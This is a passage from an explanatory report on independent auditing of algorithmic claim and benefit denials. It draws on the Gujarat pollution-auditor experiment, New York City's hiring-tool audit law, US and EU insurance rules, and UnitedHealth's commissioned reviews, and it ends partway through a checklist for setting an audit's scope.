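| **Accuracy bonus** | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

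Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where auditors placed 73% of plants and the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

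Some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. This suggests that the new system's results weren't simply due to more honest firms signing up. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the rechecks, the difference was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

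About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely shut down plants that were slightly over a limit but often acted against extreme polluters, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

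The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

### What carries over to denials

The main difficulty is the recheck, because a second doctor who rereads a refused claim gives another opinion, whereas an engineer can remeasure soot with an instrument. If an auditor finds that 20 of 100 denials were wrong and the second doctor finds 30, the auditor may have been lenient or may have read the rules differently. A bonus for agreement could encourage auditors to guess what the recheckers will think.

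The direction of the disagreements helps distinguish random mistakes from a consistent lean toward the deployer. Suppose the auditor and the rechecker differ on 30 denials out of 200. If both apply the same standard and sometimes make mistakes, each should be the stricter one about half the time. The probability that the auditor would side with the deployer in 26 or more of the 30 by chance is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the auditor might hold an honest but narrower view of the rules. To test that, the body running the audits could repeat the Gujarat comparison, checking whether the same auditor decides differently for clients who chose the firm and clients assigned to it.

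It is also unclear which part of the reform produced its effects. The researchers introduced it as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately and doubted that the parts would work alone. Without rechecks, auditors can keep the higher pay without spending it on better audits. Rechecks do less good if plants can still choose a lenient firm, and a randomly assigned auditor whose fee is too small can't afford to take the measurements. The only evidence about a single part concerns the bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. Something else could have changed then, so this is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

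Gujarat had two advantages that may be hard to reproduce. Its regulator acted on what it learned, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. An insurer has less to fear from an honest audit if no regulator reads it. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year that could visit a factory and take standard samples, but few firms can both examine a claims model and judge medical files. An auditor may need months to learn an insurer's system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such start-up costs are high. They also warn that recheckers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

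### Designing the appointment

A regulator can adopt parts of the Gujarat system or borrow rules from financial auditing. Each has a price.

| Design | What it prevents | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random assignment** | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Each new auditor must learn the system | Needs a large supply of competent auditors |
| **Pooled fees** | Rewarding or punishing the auditor through payment | A levy and a body to manage it | A fixed fee tempts the auditor to do as little as possible |
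| **Rechecks** | Careless or false reports | Reviewing part of the sample twice | Reviewers can honestly disagree |
| **Cooling-off periods** | Auditing a recent or future employer | Excludes some of the few experts | The firm still wants repeat business |
| **Limits on other services and on income from one client** | Dependence on the client | Specialist firms lose work | The client can hint at work after the audit |

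When audit fees are pooled, who manages the pool matters as much as the pooling itself. A state insurance regulator could manage the pool for private insurers. CMS would be a poor choice for WISeR because Medicare keeps most of what a false denial saves, and a benefits agency shouldn't manage the pool that pays its own auditor. Each deployer's fee should depend on the number of claims it handles, so that nothing in an audit report can change it. At 10 cents a claim, an insurer with 20 million claims a year would contribute $2 million. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit of a leading AI developer and $1 million or more for a deeper one.

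They also suggest that AI developers' liability insurers could pay for audits, since these insurers want to know the true risk before setting a premium. But this arrangement works badly for false denials, because a liability insurer loses money when someone sues and so has little reason to look for wrongly refused claimants who never complain.

The cap on income from one client can be hard to meet in a small market. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To stay under 15%, a firm needs at least seven equally large clients, so Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing may need a higher limit. They would also let a company's recent employees contribute specialist work to an audit, as long as someone else leads it.

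India's national government has since adopted some of these ideas. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the new rules assign environmental auditors at random and exclude anyone who has advised the project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits. The Gujarat results give some support to that criticism, because a plant that pays its assigned auditor can still use the fee to put pressure on them.

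### Grading independence

Two proposals from 2026 replace the label "independent" with a scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade the auditor's relationship with the audited organisation from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who audits | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The people who run the system, or the system itself | Self-audit |
| **1** | Another team in the same organisation | Self-audit |
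| **2** | An outside firm that the deployer hires and pays | Commissioned audit |
| **3** | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Appointed audit |

They place most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2. An adversarial audit is hard to place on the scale because the deployer doesn't pay for it, but the auditor usually has no enforceable right of access.

Ghanem and Al-Bander add two more grades. One measures how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, because an auditor who rereads claims with the insurer's language model may miss the same errors. The other measures how hard the evidence would be to alter. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who used the deployer's model and accepted its unverified account of events would get 0, despite scoring 3 for the appointment.

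Taking the lowest grade is a sensible precaution where the deployer supplies the data, because a respectable appointment then can't hide weak evidence. But the scheme is meant for AI agents that act with little supervision. According to the paper, a model that only scores applications for a human to decide needs just a conventional audit, and many claims and fraud tools are of that kind. The first scale is the most useful for those tools. The paper's detection rates should also be read with caution. Its figure for a typical internal audit of an agent, 5.9% of the faults the audit could in principle detect, was calculated from assumed values rather than measured. One of those assumptions is a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds.

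Brundage and colleagues tie the independence an auditor needs to the level of confidence the audit is meant to provide. At the lowest of their four levels, the auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest. The second level adds cooling-off periods, a spread of clients and published terms of engagement. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company must pay, and the fourth requires several independently selected teams. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible for AI developers, mostly for technical reasons that have little to do with payment. They also decline to recommend a particular way of paying auditors because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

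A regulator could apply the same principle to denials. An insurer's routine monthly check might need only grade 1, while a report the insurer cites in court or in its advertising should need grade 3.

### The case for audits the deployer pays for

Internal auditors can see which version of a model was running on a given day and who changed its settings, and they can ask the engineers why. An outsider may spend months requesting the same records without knowing which ones exist. Bonsall's finding that credit ratings became more accurate after companies began paying for them suggests that this access can be useful even when it comes with a conflict of interest.

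Speed matters too, because errors accumulate. If a faulty update causes 50 false denials a week, an internal team that finds the fault in two weeks limits the total to 100 denials. An appointed auditor who arrives after a year will find 2,600. Internal teams can also test a model before anyone uses it.

Commissioned audits offer some of the same access, with outside expertise that the deployer may lack. The desire to protect their reputations can also keep the firms that do them accurate. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, though this clearly wasn't enough to keep auditors honest overall.

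The contract can make a commissioned audit more trustworthy. The deployer can pay the full fee in advance, give up any right to block publication, and let the auditor draw the sample and choose the methods. It can also publish what else it buys from the auditor. These terms protect the auditor during the current job, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again, so an outside body should redo a random part of the work, including some of the denials that the auditor judged correct.

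## What the law requires of deployers and auditors

Most rules on AI in insurance and benefits let the system's deployer or developer check it. None of the rules in the table below requires someone other than the audited company to appoint the auditor, as in Gujarat. New York City's rule comes closest by requiring an outside auditor, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms.

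| Rule | Who does the check | What it must cover | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City's Local Law 144** (hiring) | An outside auditor, whom the employer or vendor can choose and pay | Selection rates by sex and race | A summary, on the employer's website |
| **US insurance commissioners' model bulletin** | The insurer | Errors and bias, by methods the insurer chooses | No, but regulators can ask for the records |
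| **Colorado's insurance rules** | The insurer | Unfair discrimination, especially by race | No, the insurer reports to the regulator |
| **State laws on medical denials** | A clinician reviews each denial | Whether the patient needs the treatment | No |
| **EU AI Act** (public benefits, life and health insurance) | Usually the system's developer | Data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other requirements | Mostly no, apart from an entry in a register |

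### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best-studied mandatory bias audit covers recruitment tools. Under New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer can use an automated tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation. The law took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

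An employer that rejects a good applicant doesn't profit from the mistake the way an insurer profits from wrongly denying a claim, because the employer still has to fill the job and may end up with someone worse. Its conflict of interest is mainly about publishing the audit, since evidence of a large gap between groups could help a rejected applicant sue. The law's record therefore shows how companies respond to a compulsory audit, but they could respond worse when the errors also make them money.

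The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines who counts as an independent auditor. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit can't work for the employer or vendor or hold a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and rehire it every year.

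The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the rule's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the overall median. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The rule's example of a hypothetical "culture fit" score includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*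 notes that the city's guidance confirms employers need not act on an audit's results.

The impact ratio would be a poor test of false denials because it ignores whether each decision was right. The invented insurer described earlier wrongly denied claims from people aged 60 or over four times as often as claims from younger people. Suppose 80 of its 100 invalid claims came from the younger group and it denied three-quarters of the invalid claims in each group. It then approved 605 of 680 claims from younger people (89%) and 275 of 320 from older people (86%). The impact ratio is 0.97, which looks excellent despite the fourfold gap in wrongful denials.

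The employer also decides whether the law applies. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 30% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 35% can avoid the audit, as long as the score never overrules anything. If the employer swaps the two weights, it needs an audit. A similar test for claims software would let an insurer avoid an audit by describing its system as advice to a human reviewer.

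### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

Those figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere.

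Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Others thought many tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year at most, because a discrimination case could cost much more.

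For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which came from 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if even one is below 0.8.

Missing data made even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the rule leaves those people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.90, while another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how many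 applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as those with known data, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used hardly any data about real applicants. The rule allows invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and in one such audit a random number generator produced the candidates' scores. The rule also lets employers that share a vendor pool their data, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

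*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to the auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, the hardest part was often getting data from the vendor, which the law doesn't oblige to cooperate. An insurer that licenses its claims model from a vendor could face the same problem. One auditor said the guidance on sampling was so thin that a dishonest auditor could pick only the rows that gave "stellar results". Another had a client that kept no records of gender and assumed half its applicants were women. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent, although the final rule doesn't count the employer's staff as independent.

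### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology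 office. The recheck exposed a weak regulator, much as rechecks by engineering colleges exposed weak auditors in Gujarat, though the 17 cases were only potential violations.

The department accepted most of the recommendations, agreeing to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes could lead to the first serious enforcement of Local Law 144, but they leave its main gaps in place. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) only orders a study of how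 such tools affect the city's own employees.

An amendment to New York State's human rights law may matter more. According to JD Supra, it covers practices that disadvantage one group more than another. An employer must be able to show that such a practice is a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice could meet the same need. This gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool and a stronger reason to keep a bad audit private.

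### American insurance rules

In the United States, the states regulate most private insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had adopted it by late 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for managing their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors, and test the systems for errors and unfair discrimination. The bulletin doesn't require an outside auditor, publication or a particular measure of bias.

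The NAIC has also drafted an AI evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for state examiners, and planned to pilot it in 2026. They cover how widely the insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems could do the most harm and what data they rely on. The answers would help an examiner decide where to look, but the insurer supplies them, and the examiner would still have to reread some files to find out which denials were wrong.

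A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, in claims as well as pricing. Detailed rules on governance and testing took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended them to health and car insurers in 2025. Insurers do the governance and testing work themselves and report to the regulator. *Auditing Work* notes that Colorado, unlike New York City, doesn't require an independent audit.

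Colorado's 2023 draft testing rule for life insurers is more specific than anything in the model bulletin. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. New York City prohibits auditors from inferring race this way. Colorado's approach would reduce the problem of missing data but introduce estimation errors. Because it would test only approvals and premiums, it would reveal little about wrongly refused claims.

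Colorado passed a separate general AI law in 2024. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to argue over its contents. The dispute matters less for insurers than for other deployers, because the law as passed treated insurers covered by the state's insurance rules as compliant.

Several states regulate medical denials directly. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that refuses or delays care as medically unnecessary. AI can assist, but it must take account of the patient's medical history, and the insurer must let regulators inspect the system. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. The clinician can catch a false denial before it reaches the patient, which an annual audit can't do. But the insurer usually employs or pays that clinician, as in WISeR, and may set how many cases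 the clinician must decide in an hour. An auditor should therefore ask how long each review took and how often clinicians disagreed with the software.

These state laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, because federal employee-benefits law overrides state insurance rules for those employers' health plans. Federal rules also override most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

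### Federal moves to override the states

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's general AI law by name, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override them. Supporters of these limits argue that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the states' rules stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

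Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't override state insurance regulation unless it specifically relates to insurance. A general federal AI law might therefore override Colorado's general AI law but not its insurance rules, though courts would probably have to decide which state rules still apply.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Insurance claims are not on the list, so a private insurer's claims tool may not count as high-risk even when its pricing tool does.

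Before selling or using a listed system, the provider (usually its developer) must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For benefits and insurance, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies, with no outside body involved. An agency that builds its own benefits model is both provider and deployer, so it certifies a tool that may save it money. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* noted that the Act, then still a proposal, gave no guidelines on auditors' independence.

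Providers can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task. This resembles the discretion that weakened Local Law 144, but the Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people. A model that scores individual claimants for fraud would normally count as profiling, so an agency couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that officials make the final decision.

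Public bodies that deploy AI, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover, have a separate duty to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it and to notify a national authority of the results. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has breached those rights, the bodies that protect such rights can ask for technical tests.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that providers need were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply to benefits and insurance systems by December 2027 at the latest. An auditor who cites the Act should first check which date applies to the system.

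### The case for self-assessment

In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers justify limiting outside assessment by citing the limited experience of existing certifiers, who mostly know product safety. They treat self-assessment as suitable for at least an initial phase. The New York audits suggest that experienced auditors are scarce, since Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 firms did the audits in the 44 reports.

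Industry in New York objected mainly over cost and control. Vendors called the proposed rules too broad and burdensome, and one hiring platform asked the city to accept an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Some auditors also wanted looser rules on independence, and one said clients needed help with their records before anyone could do a proper audit. But American financial auditors face strict limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, for the reasons the Indian credit ratings illustrate.

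Critics reply that self-assessment makes the public rely on the party with the most to lose from a bad result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* accepts that an outside auditor can save time by checking the deployer's own tests, but warns that this makes rubber-stamping more likely. Experience with Local Law 144 supports the critics on publication and scope, where employers' discretion did the most damage. It offers less support for outside auditors as a solution, because the city had them and still got partial data and almost no enforcement.

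American insurance regulators could get a more independent check without a new law. Most states already let the insurance commissioner hire outside specialists to examine an insurer and send the insurer the bill. The commissioner could choose a team of doctors and statisticians to reread a random sample of denials, and the insurer would pay for the audit but have no say in who did it.

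## Setting the questions the audit must answer

An auditor can do honest, accurate work and still miss every false denial if the client asked about something else. If an insurer asks whether its coverage rules are sound, the auditor can truthfully say yes while the insurer's staff and software misapply those rules. The invented insurer with 45 false denials in 1,000 claims would get a perfect report if all 45 came from misreading good rules. The audit's scope, meaning what the auditor will examine, therefore matters as much as the auditor's independence.

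UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest private health insurer in the United States, and has published several commissioned audits with very different scopes. Stephen Hemsley promised the first of them in June 2025, soon after becoming chief executive. At the time, the company faced public anger over refused and delayed care, and federal investigations into its Medicare billing. *UnitedHealth releases independent audit of its medical policy development practices* (Minemyer, 2026) describes the audits as part of a broader turnaround effort.

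### The 2025 review of how care is approved

UnitedHealth published three reports in December 2025. One, by FTI Consulting, covered how UnitedHealthcare decides which care to approve. The other two dealt with Medicare diagnosis coding and drug discounts.

For the report on approvals, FTI reviewed 62 earlier audits by regulators. UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context* reports that the insurer's private plans and its plans for people on low incomes were "100% compliant" with accreditation benchmarks. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, a private body that accredits health plans, gave that score. The score means that the insurer met the standards for running its reviews, not that it decided every request correctly.

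FTI did find faults. Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth releases companywide policy audit report* says that 42% of the 62 audits had no negative findings, which leaves about 36 that had at least one. In nine audits, 15% of the total and 25% of those with something to correct, the insurer had not fully corrected the problems. Healthcare Dive says the insurer took no documented corrective action in those nine, which would be worse than an incomplete correction. Counting audits also ignores how serious the faults were, so a late letter counts as much as a wrongly refused operation.

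FTI also found that the insurer had no "overarching control" to ensure it fixed what auditors found, and that its quality team focused on keeping its accreditation. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025) noted that the reports called the company's policies "robust" but also pointed to continuing problems. An earlier version of the UnitedHealth Group page listed improvements FTI had suggested, including a formal process for corrective action, but the current version leaves them out.

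The company responded to the three reports with 23 action plans, due by the end of March 2026. UnitedHealth Group's *Our Commitment to Strong Performance and Progress* (2025), a letter from Hemsley, summarises them. The company would approve its policies every year, track auditors' findings, tighten its oversight of diagnosis coding and simplify its handling of drug discounts. Better tracking could reduce false denials if auditors find them, but none of the plans described in the letter commits the company to checking whether its denials are correct.

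According to Becker's Payer Issues, the auditors did not test whether the company's controls worked and gave no opinion on whether it complied with the law. FTI looked only at current policies, not past practice, which excluded the years that had attracted the most suspicion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating its reviews over the same period. In April 2021 an internal committee approved a system called "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" after hearing that it saved reviewers six to ten minutes per request.

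A higher denial rate is an obvious reason to reread some of the denials, especially as patients are suing over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about this kind of care. The higher rate doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, and a review of current written policies can't establish whether they were.

### The 2026 review of medical policies

In November 2026 UnitedHealth published a second review, by FTI and Rubrum Advising, of how it writes its medical policies, which set out when the insurer will cover a treatment. The reviewers compared the process with outside standards and examined nine policies, on subjects from molecular tests for blood cancers to sleep apnoea. All nine met the review's criteria. The reviewers praised the team of more than 80 people who write the policies, but wanted better records of how the team chooses topics and vets experts.

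Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, points out that the reviewers did not evaluate how the insurer applies the criteria in its policies. They found some policies long, dense and difficult to use, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* (2026). The blog adds that dense wording can lead an insurer's staff to apply a sound criterion inconsistently. The finding suggests that the reviewers should have checked how often this happened, which would have required reading some denials.

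Nine policies are also a small sample. If one in ten of an insurer's policies were faulty, a random sample of nine would include none of the faulty ones 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

The reviewers singled out the policy team's use of a monthly report on appeals and overturned decisions as a strength. The team looks in it for patterns that might reveal a badly worded policy. This is sensible, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

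UnitedHealth Group's summary of the two reviews does not mention a second decision on a sample of denials, a comparison between groups of patients or any AI tool. Yet Stanford HAI cites a newspaper report that UnitedHealth has 1,000 uses of AI, some of them involving claims.

UnitedHealth says the reviews make its methods more transparent and show where to improve. It argues that clear policies turn medical evidence into consistent decisions, and that checking requests protects patients from unexpected bills and unnecessary care. A policy review can also catch errors that rereading denials might miss. If a policy requires more proof than the insurance contract allows, thousands of denials may follow the policy and still be wrong, and an auditor who compared them only with the policy would pass them all. An insurer therefore needs to review both its policies and its individual denials, and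 UnitedHealth's two reviews did only one of these.

### A review that did check individual cases

UnitedHealth commissioned a more direct test of another part of its business, the HouseCalls programme, which sends clinicians to the homes of Medicare members. The diagnoses they record can increase what Medicare pays the company. UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context* describes how FTI checked 494 diagnoses from a random sample of 200 visits in 2025 against the medical records.

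The records supported 477 of the diagnoses, or 96.6%. The company then searched for more evidence on the other 17, and FTI accepted 12 of them, which raised the result to 99%.

UnitedHealth was willing to test for unsupported diagnoses, which can profit the company just as false denials can. This is probably because Medicare audits these diagnoses itself and can demand its money back. A false denial that nobody appeals is much less risky for the company.

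The second round of checks had a flaw that could easily recur in an audit of denials. The company looked for new evidence about the 17 failures, but its summary mentions no second look at the 477 passes, so the score could only rise. If an insurer can submit more evidence to defend denials the auditor calls wrong, the auditor should also look for more evidence about a random sample of the denials that passed.

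### What state examiners looked at

State regulators use market conduct examinations to check how insurers treat their customers. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) covers the same insurer's business from 2018 to 2020. The examiners read random samples of 37 files each for reviews before, during and after treatment, and 107 files on members' complaints and appeals.

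They found two claims that the insurer had denied after approving the treatment. In another case, a patient was five days into a detoxification and rehabilitation programme when the provider asked for more days in hospital. The insurer's reviewer refused the request even though the insurer's own criteria supported it. The insurer later paid for additional days. A review of written policies would have missed all three errors, because the policies didn't cause them.

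The files also showed that clinicians from the wrong specialty had reviewed five of the refusals, and that 13 of the 37 files on reviews after treatment contained refusals with no written clinical reason. The insurer had delegated many reviews to other companies, which handled 170,979 Missouri files over the three years, and it carried out six file reviews to check their work.

The Missouri examination has limits too. The examiners found two wrongly denied claims in 37 files, or 5.4%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 18%. They reported no comparison between groups of patients and no test of an AI tool. Their final report appeared almost five years after the period it covers.

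An appointed auditor can also have a narrow scope. For the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Report on the Limited Scope Market Conduct Examination of UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company*, consultants working for the state analysed the insurer's figures for 2022. Of the requests for advance approval, the insurer had granted 85.5% for medical care, 96.5% for mental health care and 98.6% for addiction treatment. The consultants had no concerns about these figures, but they read none of the files behind them. A high approval rate doesn't show whether the denials were right.

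The consultants also asked why the insurer had reversed its position, fully or partly, in 16 complaints and appeals about mental health and addiction care, and whether its own mistakes were to blame. The insurer replied that it had received new information. That may be true, but an auditor should check the original files, which might have contained the necessary information from the start.

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Material examined | Individual decisions reread? | Groups compared |
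|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care approvals, 2025** | UnitedHealth | 62 earlier audits and current policies | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| **Medical policies, 2026** | UnitedHealth | The writing process and nine policies | No | None mentioned |
| **HouseCalls, 2026** | UnitedHealth | 494 diagnoses | Yes, but not denials | None mentioned |
| **Missouri, 2025** | The state | 218 files | Yes | None reported |
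| **Massachusetts, 2026** | The state | Company totals, policies and complaint logs | No | Types of care, but not groups of patients |

### What insurers say about testing for bias

The wording of a question can also make testing look more thorough than it is. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84% of the 93 health insurers that responded to the regulators' survey used AI. When asked "Does your company test for bias in algorithmic outcomes?", 63 companies said yes and 21 said no. When asked the same about the data behind their models, 59 said yes and 25 said no.

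These questions concern the company as a whole. An insurer that tests only its marketing model can truthfully answer yes, even if it has never tested the tool that helps its staff refuse care. The wording also doesn't specify which groups the insurer should compare or what counts as an error.

The insurers' descriptions of their tests vary widely. One compared its model's errors by age, race and gender, using what later happened to the patients. Another wrote only "Statistical Analysis". A third said that it tested the applications it built itself, but that its survey answers mainly concerned models from outside vendors. One insurer's daily audit counts a model as wrong only when an employee corrects it, so a mistake the employee misses counts as a success.

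Of the 84 insurers that answered, 77 had principles for governing AI that were similar to the regulators' own, but only 53 documented their work on unfair discrimination. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was obeying the law, which may have encouraged candour, but the answers are still self-reported.

It would be more useful to ask, "For each tool that can contribute to a denial, what was the false denial rate in each age group, and when did you last measure it?" An insurer that has never reread its denials couldn't answer this question.

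### Why a deployer may prefer not to know

Finding false denials can cost an insurer far less than correcting them. Suppose an insurer denies 50,000 claims a year, worth an average of $2,000 each. It could pay doctors $150 a file to review 400 of the denials, for a total of $60,000. If the doctors found that 20% were wrong, that would imply about 10,000 false denials a year, worth $20 million. The insurer would then have to repay money that had looked like an ordinary saving, or explain why it would not.

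Lawyers may also discourage testing because the other side in an American lawsuit can often demand internal documents. A report showing that a tool wrongly refuses older patients more often than younger ones would be evidence of the error and of the company's knowledge of it. The company would then have to fix the tool quickly or defend its continued use. Without a test, it can say it didn't know. The New York employers that paid for bias audits and then withheld them may have had similar worries.

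Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an audit, because American law can protect confidential legal advice from disclosure. Some states, including Illinois, also protect certain compliance audits that insurers carry out on themselves. These protections make it safer for insurers to look for errors, but they can keep the results from the people whose claims were refused. A regulator could let the insurer keep its working papers private but require it to report the error rate and reopen the affected cases.

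An insurer may have practical reasons, rather than bad faith, for leaving a tool untested. It may lack data on its members' race, and 52 of the 84 insurers in the survey did not use statistical methods to infer such characteristics. Some said they were only beginning to work out how to audit vendors' tools. Stanford HAI also doubts that an insurer with 1,000 tools can oversee them all properly. These are reasons to start with the tools that can lead to a denial, but they don't justify leaving those tools out.

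Ignorance is also risky for the insurer. A regulator or court may eventually order the same test, and by then the insurer may owe several years of payments instead of one.

### A checklist for the scope

The auditor and the client should settle six points in writing before anyone sees the results.

| Item | What the scope should include | A suspicious omission |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision** | Every outcome that leaves someone without all or part of what they claimed, including requests that staff close as incomplete | The auditor examines policies, training or approvals, but no denials |
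| **The path** | The model's output, what the human reviewer saw and did, and the appeal | The auditor tests only the model, or ignores it because a person signed the denial |
| **The error** | False denials, counted separately from false approvals | The report will give overall accuracy, or only the claims that the deployer wrongly paid |
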